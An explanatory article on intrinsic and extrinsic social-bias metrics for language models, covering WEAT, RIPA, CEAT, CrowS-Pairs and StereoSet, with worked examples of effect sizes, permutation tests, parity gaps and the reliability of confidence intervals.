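# Intrinsic and extrinsic bias metrics in language models and the reliability of their confidence intervals

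## What bias metrics measure and what a confidence interval covers

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. It also learns social bias, along with grammar and facts. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) defines social bias broadly as "disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups" that grow out of historical and structural differences in power. A bias metric measures some part of this as a number, such as how strongly a model links women with nursing or how much more often it rejects applicants from one group. Researchers compute these numbers from very different material, so two metrics called "gender bias" can rank the same models differently. The numbers also come from samples of words, sentences or job postings, and another sample would have given a somewhat different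 score. Researchers usually report the size of this variation with a confidence interval.

### One stereotype in four places

The association between nurses and women appears throughout research on bias, and metrics for it differ in how directly they measure something a person would notice.

Early work looked at word embeddings. An embedding assigns each word a vector, which is a list of numbers that a program learns from the company the word keeps in text. Words with similar meanings end up with vectors that point in similar directions, and the standard measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

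cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) ranked occupations along the direction from "he" to "she" in an embedding trained on Google News. Nurse came second at the "she" end, behind homemaker. Counting phrases would have missed this, because writers tend to leave out what readers already expect, so "male nurse" is several times more frequent in text than "female nurse". The paper treated the difference between the word's distances to "woman" and "man" as the sign of possible bias, rather than its closeness to "woman" alone, since nurses are human and the word is fairly close to "man" too. A simple association score is therefore a difference, cos(nurse, woman) − cos(nurse, man), and the Word Embedding Association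 Test (WEAT) combines such differences over lists of words.

Later models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities by dividing each token's e^z by the sum of e^z over the whole vocabulary. Anyone with access to these probabilities can measure a stereotype directly. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which mainly studies OpenAI's early model GPT-2, gives the probabilities after the prompt "The nurse said that" as about 22.4% for "she" and 3.1% for "he", with the remaining three quarters going to other words. That makes "he" 0.14 times as likely as "she". With "man" in place of "nurse", "he" was about 13 times as likely as "she", which gives some idea of how far the ratio moves when the noun specifies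 the gender.

In pronoun resolution, a system must decide whom a pronoun refers to. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, give the example "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming." The farmer is the one screaming, whether the pronoun is "she" or "he". A system that relies on the stereotype gets the "he" sentence right but links "she" to the nurse. Over many such sentences, of which WinoBias is the best-known collection, this produces a difference in error rates. The problem persists in newer systems. *Correct-Detect* (2025) found that language models were less accurate on sentences with female pronouns and names than on those with male ones, while human accuracy on the two sets was close, at 49% and 53%.

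Developers have often built such systems by fine-tuning: they take a model already trained on general text and train it further on a smaller set of examples of one task. Many current applications skip that step and simply instruct a general model in words. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told models to act as a hiring manager and to answer "yes" or "no" to one candidate profile at a time. The profiles came in pairs, identical except for the name. Their gender gap, in percentage points, is

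gap = [P(yes | male name) − P(yes | female name)] × 100

This is a counterfactual gap, because only the group signalled in the input changes. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the twelve later models significantly favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two equally qualified résumés for jobs including nurse practitioner. Parity in this test means models choose each group half the time.

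Small changes in the hiring question can alter the result. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026), 22 models chose between a man's and a woman's CV for 70 professions, and they picked the woman's 56.9% of the time. When the models rated CVs one by one, the difference was negligible. Salary estimates favored men in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). The male version of a résumé got the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and recruiter role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. However, part of that gap came from wording, because the men's versions also had adjectives such as "decisive" and the women's had ones such as "empathetic". Knowing that "nurse" lies close to "she" in a model's embeddings would not have predicted which gender each test favored.

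### Intrinsic and extrinsic metrics

An intrinsic metric is a bias score computed outside any application, either from a model's internal representations (such as the distance between word vectors) or from the probabilities it assigns to text (such as the probability of "she"). An extrinsic metric is a score computed from a model's behaviour on a task, such as the error rate in pronoun resolution or the callback gap.

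The line between intrinsic and extrinsic metrics has moved. When researchers studied embeddings, they counted only measures of the embeddings' geometry as intrinsic and treated predicting a word as a task. Tests on predicted probabilities are now often called intrinsic, although *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) points out that one could get the same number by having the model write many completions and counting pronouns. This works because a model can generate text by sampling. It draws a token at random according to its probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats, so one prompt can yield many texts. A single reply isn't enough to recover a probability. In an example from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Claude 3 Sonnet was asked to complete "I asked the nurse a question, and" and offered five endings in one reply, three with "she" and two with "he".

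Some researchers instead call bias intrinsic if it is present before fine-tuning and extrinsic if it arises during fine-tuning. Gallegos and colleagues object that most metrics can then serve as either intrinsic or extrinsic metrics, and prefer to sort them by whether they use embeddings, probabilities or generated text. Doan, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained*, add that the intrinsic-extrinsic division does not apply straightforwardly to large prompted models, since outsiders usually cannot inspect their internal representations.

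### Four gaps from the same decisions

When a system makes yes-or-no decisions and the right answers are known, a confusion table for each group contains all the data needed to compute the common parity measures. In an invented example, a screener handles 100 women and 100 men applying for nursing posts, and half of each group is qualified.

| Women | Invited | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 40 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
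| Unqualified | 10 false positives (FP) | 40 true negatives (TN) |

| Men | Invited | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 30 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) |
| Unqualified | 5 false positives (FP) | 45 true negatives (TN) |

A parity gap is the difference between two groups in some rate, and the choice of rate is the choice of what fairness means.

| Criterion | Rate that should be equal | Women | Men | Women minus men |
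|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate: (TP + FP) / everyone | 0.50 | 0.35 | +0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate, or recall: TP / (TP + FN) | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| No false positive rate gap | False positive rate: FP / (FP + TN) | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| Predictive parity | Precision: TP / (TP + FP) | 0.80 | 0.86 | −0.06 |

The screener favours women on the first three rows. The sign flips on the last row, where an invited man is slightly more likely to be qualified than an invited woman because the screener applied a stricter standard to men. All four gaps are signed, so they show which group has the higher rate. An absolute gap drops the sign, as does the general definition in Gallegos and colleagues, which requires |M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε for a chosen rate M, any two groups G and G′ and a small tolerance ε.

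Demographic parity, unlike the other measures, ignores who is qualified. If 60 of the women and 40 of the men had been qualified, a screener that made no errors would show a 20-point selection gap and no gap on any other row. The choice among the error-based measures depends on the harm each error causes. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues consider false negatives the more serious problem in pronoun resolution, where they mean the system fails to recognise women as farmers or chief executives. In hate speech detection they count both kinds of error, since false positives censor harmless posts and false negatives let abuse through.

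### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

The screener invited 30 of 50 qualified men, a rate of p = 0.60. Another 50 qualified men would probably have produced a slightly different rate. The standard error gives the typical size of that fluctuation. For a proportion from n independent cases it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069

The textbook 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 0.46 to 0.74. The 95% describes the procedure, not any single interval. If someone repeatedly drew 50 new men and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate.

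Coverage is the share of intervals that actually contain the true value, and it can fall short of the stated level. If the true false positive rate is 10%, again with 50 cases, the textbook interval contains the true value in only about 88% of repetitions. Most of the misses occur in samples with two or fewer false positives. The low count reduces both the estimate and the standard error calculated from it, so the interval is both too low and too narrow. Bias scores often rest on rare events in small groups, where this problem is most severe.

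A confidence interval around a bias score indicates how much the score would vary if the researchers drew their sample again. It does not measure the model's confidence in its answers, which is the probability the model gives to a word such as "she" or "nurse". Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) build that probability into a fairness metric in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, and Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) compare it with human judgments in *The Confidence Trap*.

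### What can vary, and what the interval includes

In the example, the only random step is drawing the 50 men. A bias score for a language model usually has more sources of variation.

The test items are the most obvious source of variation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note that all intrinsic metrics are sensitive to the word lists they use. The surrounding text also matters. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment that placed a sentence with a gendered pronoun before a fill-in-the-pronoun test about occupations, and the pronoun probabilities became unstable in every model. In that sense, a score from one phrasing of a prompt is a sample of size one from the possible phrasings.

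When a metric scores generated text, sampling adds randomness to the result. Gao and colleagues removed this randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable token. This makes the experiment cleaner, but an employer who runs the same model at a nonzero temperature will still get random variation.

When there are too many generated texts to read, researchers use a classifier to score them for toxicity, and the classifier's errors affect the result. Gallegos and colleagues cite evidence that toxicity detectors misclassify tweets in African-American English as negative more often than tweets in Standard American English. Errors like these produce statistical bias, which is the average error of an estimator, and a larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

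The training run is the hardest part to repeat. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the text in random order, so a second run on the same data gives a different model, possibly with a different bias score. This hardly matters for an audit of one finished product, but it matters a great deal for a claim that a training method reduces bias. A confidence interval for such a claim requires more than one model per method.

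Which of these an interval includes depends on the sampling unit, the thing the analyst treats as drawn at random. Rozado puts the odds that a model picks the woman at 1.32, with an interval from 1.29 to 1.35. Treating all 30,690 decisions as independent gives those limits. The decisions are not quite independent, because 22 models judged candidates for the same 700 job descriptions, and each pair of CVs appeared twice with the names swapped. If the models respond similarly to a given description, the true uncertainty is larger than stated. The swap reduces the uncertainty, because a model that judges by content alone picks the woman exactly once in each pair of presentations. The net effect is unclear without the individual decisions.

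Gao and colleagues used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, in this case job postings. They drew 6,006 postings with replacement 2,000 times, recomputed the gap each time and took the middle 95% of the results. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the estimated gap was +1.92 points, with an interval of +1.71 to +2.13. The model gave the man and the woman different answers in 2,577 of 48,048 pairs, favouring the man in 1,750 and the woman in 827. A calculation from these counts that treats every pair as independent gives the same limits to two decimals, so grouping by posting, though the safer choice, made no difference here. The prompt had a single wording and the names came from fixed lists, so the interval covers the variation expected from a new sample of similar postings, but not how a different prompt or set of names would change the gap.

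## The Word Embedding Association Test

WEAT averages association scores over lists of words, because the score for a single word such as "nurse" could differ from the score for another word with the same meaning. Its design comes from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. People taking the IAT sort words into paired categories as fast as they can. They are much quicker when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant words than when the pairs are swapped, and psychologists interpret the difference in speed as the strength of an association.

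Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, kept the psychologists' word lists and replaced reaction time with cosine similarity. Their vectors came from GloVe, a widely used embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. All ten tests came out in the expected direction. Five are below, with p-values rounded up.

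| Target words | Attribute words | Targets per side | IAT effect size | WEAT effect size | WEAT p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 25 | 1.35 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.17 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 8 | 0.72 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.018 |
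| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 8 | 1.47 | 1.24 | 10⁻² |

The two columns of effect sizes are not directly comparable, because the IAT's come from variation between people and WEAT's from variation between words. A high WEAT score also does not necessarily reflect prejudice. In a related test, the gender association of 50 occupation words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in those jobs in the United States.

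### A worked example

WEAT uses two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. In this invented example, X contains men's names and Y contains women's names. A contains the career words office (1, 0) and salary (4, −3), and B contains the family words home (0, 1) and children (−3, 4), with each word's vector in parentheses. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

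The association of a target word w is its average cosine with the first attribute list minus its average cosine with the second:

s(w, A, B) = mean over A of cos(w, a) − mean over B of cos(w, b)

John's vector is (24, 7), which has length 25, so cos(John, office) = (24 × 1 + 7 × 0) / (25 × 1) = 0.96. The other cosines follow in the same way.

| Name | Vector | office | salary | home | children | Association s |
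|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | (24, 7) | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −0.35 | +0.816 |
| Paul | (3, 4) | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.28 | −0.240 |
| Amy | (4, 3) | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.00 | +0.240 |
| Lisa | (7, 24) | 0.28 | −0.35 | 0.96 | 0.60 | −0.816 |

The test statistic adds up the associations on each side and subtracts:

S = (0.816 − 0.240) − (0.240 − 0.816) = 1.152

The effect size d uses means instead of sums, and divides by the standard deviation of all four associations, which is 0.601:

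d = (0.288 − (−0.288)) / 0.601 ≈ 0.96

Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.8 large. The effect here is large even though one woman's name is closer to the career words than one of the men's names is.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the associations. If all four were a hundredth of their size, d would still be 0.96. It reaches its maximum of 2 when every word in X has one association and every word in Y has another, however close those two values are. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the two lists separate, and finding how far apart they are requires the raw cosines.

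### The permutation test

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. WEAT gets its p-value by shuffling. It pools the target words, splits them into two equal lists in every possible way, and recomputes S each time. (The original paper's text describes shuffling the attribute words, but its formula shuffles the targets, and later papers follow the formula.)

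Four names allow six splits. Only one, John and Amy against Paul and Lisa, gives an S larger than 1.152, so p = 1/6, or about 0.17. With so few words, the test provides hardly any evidence. Even the most extreme split would come up by chance one time in six, and the formula would give it a p-value of zero only because it counts splits whose S is strictly larger than the observed value.

Sixteen target words can be split into two sets of eight in 16! / (8! × 8!) = 12,870 ways. A p-value of 0.018 for mathematics and arts means that about 230 of these splits give a larger test statistic than the real split. With 25 words per set, there are more than 100 trillion splits, so programs draw a random sample. The PsychWordVec R function described in *Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) and Single-Category WEAT* draws 10,000 by default and reports a two-sided p-value, which also counts extreme splits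 in the opposite direction. The original test is one-sided, so the same vectors can produce a p-value roughly twice as large in one program as in another.

A small p-value means that an arbitrary division of these target words would rarely separate them as well as the actual division does. The test holds the attribute words, the training text and the training run fixed. An embedding gives something like an average over everyone who wrote the text, and Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan acknowledge in the 2016 preprint of the same work, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, that there is "no way to observe variation between subjects or between trials".

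The original test has no confidence interval. An R package, r-universe's *Tools and replication materials for Caliskan, Bryson, and Narayanan (2017)* (2024), offers bootstrapped versions that do. One can also estimate a rough interval from the published numbers alone by treating the eight targets on each side as random draws from larger pools of similar words with normally distributed associations. This gives 95% intervals of about 0.1 to 1.5 for the mathematics and arts effect size of 1.06, and about 1.5 to 1.9 for the names and careers effect size of 1.81. The association between men's names and careers should therefore remain strong with other similar names, while the mathematics effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

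Under the same assumptions, when there is no true difference, the absolute effect size still averages about 0.42 with eight words per side, as in the gender tests, and exceeds 0.8 in about one test in eight. With 25 words per side, as in the flower test, the average falls to 0.23. An effect size of 0.5 is therefore weaker evidence of a true difference in the gender tests than in the flower test.

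### How much the word lists matter

Tests with one word per list show how easily the choice of words can decide the result. In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) compared "door" with "curtain". "Door" was the more male word when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but the more female word when they were "man" and "woman". The effect size was 2.0 in both cases. A test with only two target words always gives an effect size of 2 or −2, because there can be no variation within a list.

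The paper calls these associations highly significant because the p-value was 0.0. But two words can be split in only two ways, so the p-value can only be 0 or 0.5. The example is a useful warning about effect sizes, but it shows little about how the test behaves with eight or 25 words.

Longer lists cause problems too. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on bias measurement. Seven of the papers had reused lists from earlier work, often on a different kind of text. To test whether the choice of list mattered, Antoniak and Mimno measured how close six published lists of words for women were to a set of unpleasant words. The results were similar across lists in an embedding trained on romance reviews from the book site Goodreads, but varied widely in one trained on reviews of history and biography. One list consisted of words like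 "nanny", "counselor" and "socialite", so it measured attitudes to certain jobs as much as attitudes to women.

They also checked whether paired lists were distinct enough to compare. Their coherence score ranks the whole vocabulary along the direction that separates two lists, then measures the distance between the lists' average ranks on a scale from 0 to 1. Career and family words scored 0.933. A pair of lists meant to represent Black and white surnames scored 0.050, and both lists included "Harris" and "Robinson". A permutation test would still run on those lists without an error message.

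The choice of attribute words affects what the score measures. The standard list of unpleasant words includes "poverty", "jail" and "divorce" alongside "vomit" and "stink". A group's names could be close to "poverty" and "jail" because newspapers mention the group in stories about poverty and imprisonment, and the score cannot distinguish this from general dislike.

### Word frequency and RIPA

Cosine similarity divides by the length of each vector, and in common embeddings the length depends on how often a word occurs. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that this alone can create an association. Suppose a neutral word's vector has length 1 and the same inner product, 2, with the vectors for "he" and "she". If the "he" vector has length 5 and the "she" vector has length 4, the cosines are 0.4 and 0.5, and the neutral word appears female. Under their assumptions, the association is zero only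 if the two attribute words are equally frequent. They conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, although such an error could also offset a real association and hide it.

Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, tested how word frequency affects measured gender bias. They made five shuffled copies of English Wikipedia, in which "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. Shuffling preserves every word's frequency but removes every real association. They then trained embeddings on the copies using GloVe and skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), the method behind many word2vec embeddings. Embeddings from both methods still showed gender bias. Male bias grew with a word's frequency, and the effects were large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times.

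Their measure scores one word at a time, whereas WEAT subtracts the scores of one target list from those of another. The subtraction largely cancels a frequency effect common to both lists, but not when the words in one list are much more common than those in the other, as may happen with names from a majority and a minority group.

As a replacement for WEAT, Ethayarajh and colleagues propose the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a pair of words such as "man" and "woman", it takes the difference between their vectors, scales it to length 1, and multiplies it with the vector of the word under test:

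RIPA(w) = w · b, where b = (x − y) / ‖x − y‖

With several pairs, b is the main direction that their differences share. RIPA does not divide by the lengths of the separate attribute vectors, so it avoids the frequency problem described above. If SGNS vectors reproduced the corpus statistics perfectly, RIPA would be proportional to log[p(w | x) / p(w | y)], the log of the ratio of w's probability near x to its probability near y.

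This allows researchers to compare an embedding with its training text. On Wikipedia, "nurse" scored −0.190 in the text and −1.047 in the embedding, where negative scores indicate a female association. Across 68 gender-stereotyped words, the average absolute score rose from 0.253 in the text to 0.450 in the embedding. For 200 randomly chosen neutral words, it changed little, from 0.125 to 0.119. Part of the bias that researchers measure in an embedding therefore comes from amplification by the training method, which matters when they use WEAT to study what a society writes.

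Ethayarajh and colleagues, who introduced RIPA, deliberately left out a significance test because word vectors do not record how many co-occurrences an association rests on. An association based on thousands is more trustworthy than one based on five. They consider WEAT's p-value misleading for the same reason. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) works around this by training ten embeddings with each method and reporting the minimum, median and maximum RIPA to show how much the score varies between trained embeddings. It also warns that the way words are paired can change scores significantly, while Ethayarajh and colleagues expect little change as long as the pairs have roughly the same difference vector.

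Valentini and colleagues prefer a score computed directly from co-occurrence counts, log[P(w | A) / P(w | B)], which compares how often a word occurs near female and near male words. In the shuffled corpora, it had a slight male skew but no clear dependence on frequency. The counts also give an approximate standard error. If a word occurred 40 times near female words and 20 times near male ones, the standard error of the log ratio would be about √(1/40 + 1/20) = 0.27, provided the occurrences were independent. However, the score misses indirect associations, such as those between words that never appear together but share many neighbours, which can be close in an embedding.

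### A Bayesian reanalysis

WEAT averages the cosines for each target word before testing, which discards the variation among individual word pairs. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, argue that this produces false confidence. They simulated two lists of eight words with no real difference between them and picked out an unusual sample with an effect size of 1.27. The individual cosine distances in that sample differed little between the lists. For distance to the first set of attributes, the 95% interval for the difference was 0.005 to 0.061, and the interval for the second set included zero.

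They mistakenly claim that around 38% of samples with no real difference give an effect at least as extreme. In their own setup, the share is below 1%. The permutation test does protect against chance differences between the target words. The example does show that an effect size can exceed 1 when the cosines differ by a few hundredths.

Their alternative is a hierarchical Bayesian model. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes which values are plausible before seeing the data, and updates it using the data. This model treats each cosine distance as a separate data point. For each target word, it estimates four average distances: to attributes stereotypically linked with the word, to attributes from other stereotypes, to neutral human attributes, and to unrelated words such as "ballpark". The model assumes that the words' averages come from shared distributions,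 so the estimates for a word with little data also draw on data from the other words. The results are 89% posterior intervals, which contain the true value with 89% probability if the model and the prior are right.

The intervals were fairly wide, and most differences were small. For mathematics and arts, in an embedding trained on Reddit, the analysis found no clear evidence that distances differed systematically. For flowers and insects, the stereotypical attributes were somewhat closer, but by very little compared with neutral words. Gender words in the Reddit embedding were at a distance of about 0.6 from occupations stereotyped for either gender and about 0.9 from neutral words. Occupations as a whole were therefore closer to gendered words than neutral words were, but there was no clear sign that "he" was closer to male occupations than to female ones. WEAT would miss that pattern because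 it doesn't include neutral words for comparison.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak judged differences by whether intervals overlapped. They admit this is crude, since two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is clearly above zero. Their model also gives each target word its own average but does nothing similar for attribute words. An odd attribute such as "hairy" affects its distance to every target, so a model that treats those distances as separate evidence will still understate the uncertainty. This analysis, too, holds the corpus and the training run fixed.

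### From words to sentences and contexts

GloVe gives "nurse" the same vector in every sentence. Later models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, compute a new vector for a word each time it appears, so anyone applying WEAT to these models needs some way of choosing among a word's vectors.

The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word into a plain template such as "This is a[n] …", as *MABEL* (2022) describes, and runs WEAT on the vectors for whole sentences. The paper that introduced it, *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), found many significant effects, but also results that changed in counterintuitive ways with the words and sentences used. It suggests that the templates may carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for sentence vectors. Either problem would limit the results to the sentences tested.

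*Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) also compared the vector of the word itself within the template. *Mind Your Bias* (2022) explains that this avoids interference from the rest of the sentence. Results still differed sharply between models. Of 21 tests on combinations of race and gender, 71% showed a significant positive effect for one version of BERT, 38% for another, and 10% for the larger of two GPT-2 models.

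The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) treats context as something to sample. It collects real sentences containing each word, usually from Reddit, draws one vector per word at random, and computes a WEAT effect size. By default it repeats this 10,000 times, according to *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022). It then combines the results with a random-effects model, a method from medicine for pooling trials whose true effects may differ. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) gives the weights:

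combined effect = Σ vᵢESᵢ / Σ vᵢ, where vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + σ²)

ESᵢ is the effect size in draw i, Vᵢ is the uncertainty within that draw, and σ² is the variance between draws. Draws with a larger Vᵢ get less weight. For BERT, Doan and colleagues report combined effects of 0.65 for flowers and insects and 0.49 for European American and African American names.

The pooling accounts for variation across contexts, which neither WEAT nor SEAT covers, but it can also make the interval far too narrow. The standard error of the combined effect is 1/√(Σ vᵢ), so if each draw had a total variance of 0.25, 10,000 draws would give √(0.25 / 10,000) = 0.005. Doubling the precision would require only more computing time. In medicine, each trial recruits new patients, so the trials' errors tend to cancel. CEAT's draws all use the same words, so an unrepresentative list biases all 10,000 effect sizes in the same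 direction. The interval therefore describes the average over Reddit contexts for a fixed set of words. How much the score changes from context to context is measured by σ, which does not shrink as draws accumulate.

### Distorted geometry and recent uses

All these tests assume that a cosine near zero means "unrelated". This assumption fails in many models because the vectors crowd into a narrow part of the space. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, measured the average cosine between randomly sampled vectors as 0.997 in GPT-2, 0.821 in BERT and 0.192 in a small version of GloVe. They corrected for this by whitening, which subtracts the average vector and rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. They ran the ten original WEAT tests on seven models before and after whitening.

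After whitening, 12 of the 70 results stopped being significant and 10 became significant. GPT-2 initially associated weapons with pleasant words more than it did musical instruments (d = −0.87), but whitening reversed the effect to +1.05. In GloVe, the effect size for the larger test of racial names fell from 0.95 to 0.24. The effect size for names and careers hardly changed, from 1.72 to 1.63 in GloVe and from 1.89 to 1.81 in word2vec.

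Whether the corrected scores are better depends on the model. The evidence is strong for GPT-2, where the correlation between cosines and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.263 to 0.620. For word2vec, the changes were small and mixed, yet three of its ten bias results still crossed the significance threshold. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, had an average cosine of 0.954 and only one such change. A permutation test cannot detect the distortion because it shuffles words within the same distorted space.

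Researchers are still finding new uses for the method. Ono and colleagues list versions for speech models, health care and, in 2026, text-to-video generators. *POLAR* (2026) computes an effect size and p-value for each social media user, to show whether a stereotype is widespread or concentrated in a few accounts.

Communication researchers train embeddings on news archives to study how the press portrays minorities. In *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?*, Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers perceive the associations that embedding scores measure. They removed every mention of a group from a news corpus, inserted selected sets of sentences about it, and measured the associations in the modified corpus. Survey participants then read shorter versions of the same sets. Their impressions of how the text portrayed the group agreed with the embedding scores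 across the experimental conditions. This is good evidence that the scores reflect something readers perceive in the text, but the study did not test whether the scores predict errors in applications built on the embedding.

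## CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which read bias from sentence probabilities

A likelihood-based metric compares the probabilities that a model gives to two versions of a sentence, without using word vectors. Researchers first built such metrics for masked language models like BERT, which learn to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, both from 2020, are widely used sets of sentences for these metrics. *DebiasRAG* (2026) still uses both as standard benchmarks to test a new method for reducing bias.

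### Dividing by a prior

BERT may give "he" a higher probability than "she" in "___ is a programmer" partly because "he" is the more common word. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, correct for this with a second measurement. They hide the pronoun and record the probability of "he", p_target. Then they hide "programmer" as well and record the probability of "he" again. This value, p_prior, shows how likely "he" is in such a sentence when the job is unknown. The log probability bias score compares the two pronouns:

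score = log[p_target(he) / p_prior(he)] − log[p_target(she) / p_prior(she)]

Suppose "he" has a probability of 0.60 with the job visible and 0.50 with it hidden, and "she" has 0.10 and 0.20. With natural logarithms, the score is log(0.60/0.50) − log(0.10/0.20) = 0.182 + 0.693 = 0.875. Without the prior probabilities, which are the ones with the job hidden, the score would be log(0.60/0.10) = 1.792, and about half of that would come from "he" being more probable than "she" even when the job is hidden.

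Kurita and colleagues applied the score to the word lists of five WEAT tests. All five associations in BERT were significant at the 0.01 level, while WEAT on BERT's vectors found none of them significant. The comparison is imperfect because they also replaced many of the original target words with common ones like "he" and "women" to keep the sentences grammatical.

Their results for personality traits still show a general male association after correction for the prior. BERT associated 80.0% of positive traits more strongly with "he" than with "she", and did the same for 78.9% of negative traits. A male association with "honest" is therefore weak evidence of how the model portrays men, since most negative traits show a male association too.

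### How CrowS-Pairs scores a pair

For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers in the United States to write a sentence about a disadvantaged group, then copy it and change only the words that identify the group. One pair describes a discovery "you wouldn't expect" from a female astrophysicist in one sentence and from a male astrophysicist in the other. Other crowdworkers then checked the 2,000 pairs, and 1,508 remained, in nine categories of bias.

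Kurita and colleagues score the group word. CrowS-Pairs leaves the group words visible and scores the words that both sentences share, because a name like "John" could win simply by being more common than "Shaniqua". The procedure hides one shared token at a time, records the probability the model gives to the correct token, and adds up the logarithms:

score(S) = Σ log P(uᵢ | all other tokens in S), for every shared token uᵢ

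Here is the calculation for an invented pair, "Women are bad drivers" and "Men are bad drivers", with invented probabilities.

| Hidden word | Probability in the sentence about women | Probability in the sentence about men |
|---|---|---|
| are | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| bad | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| drivers | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| Sum of logs | −6.54 | −7.10 |

The sentence about women has the higher sum, so the pair counts as favoring the stereotype. This sum, called a pseudo-log-likelihood, is not the sentence's log probability, because each word's probability depends on the words both before and after it.

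A model's CrowS-Pairs score is the percentage of pairs in which it rates the more stereotyped sentence as more likely. BERT scored 60.5%, and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 64.1% and 67.0%. Nangia and colleagues set 50% as the ideal. Pikuliak, Beňová and Bachratý (2023), in *In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures*, question that target because a person who preferred the stereotyped sentence half the time would probably be considered biased.

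### StereoSet and the ICAT score

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) keeps the group fixed and changes what the sentence says about it. In "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (a stereotype), "determined" (an anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). The unrelated option tests whether the model can handle ordinary language.

The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of comparisons in which a meaningful option gets a higher probability than the unrelated one. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage in which the stereotype gets a higher probability than the anti-stereotype. The Idealized Context Association Test (ICAT) combines them:

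ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

A model scores 100 on ICAT if it always prefers meaningful sentences to meaningless ones and favors neither stereotypes nor anti-stereotypes, 0 if it always picks the stereotype, and 50 if it guesses at random. On the development set, the smallest GPT-2 had an LMS of 83.7 and an SS of 57.0, for an ICAT of 71.9. GPT-2 large modeled language better (LMS 88.9) but preferred stereotypes more often (SS 61.9), and its ICAT was lower, at 67.8.

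The combined score doesn't show which part changed. A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 gets an ICAT of 72, and so does a perfectly balanced model with an LMS of 72 and an SS of 50. A developer who wants less stereotyping should therefore look at SS by itself.

In half of StereoSet's examples, a whole sentence follows the one that names the group. For these, Nadeem and colleagues used a classifier that predicts whether one sentence follows another. BERT comes with such a classifier, but they had to train one for each of the other models, so those models' scores also depend on the added training.

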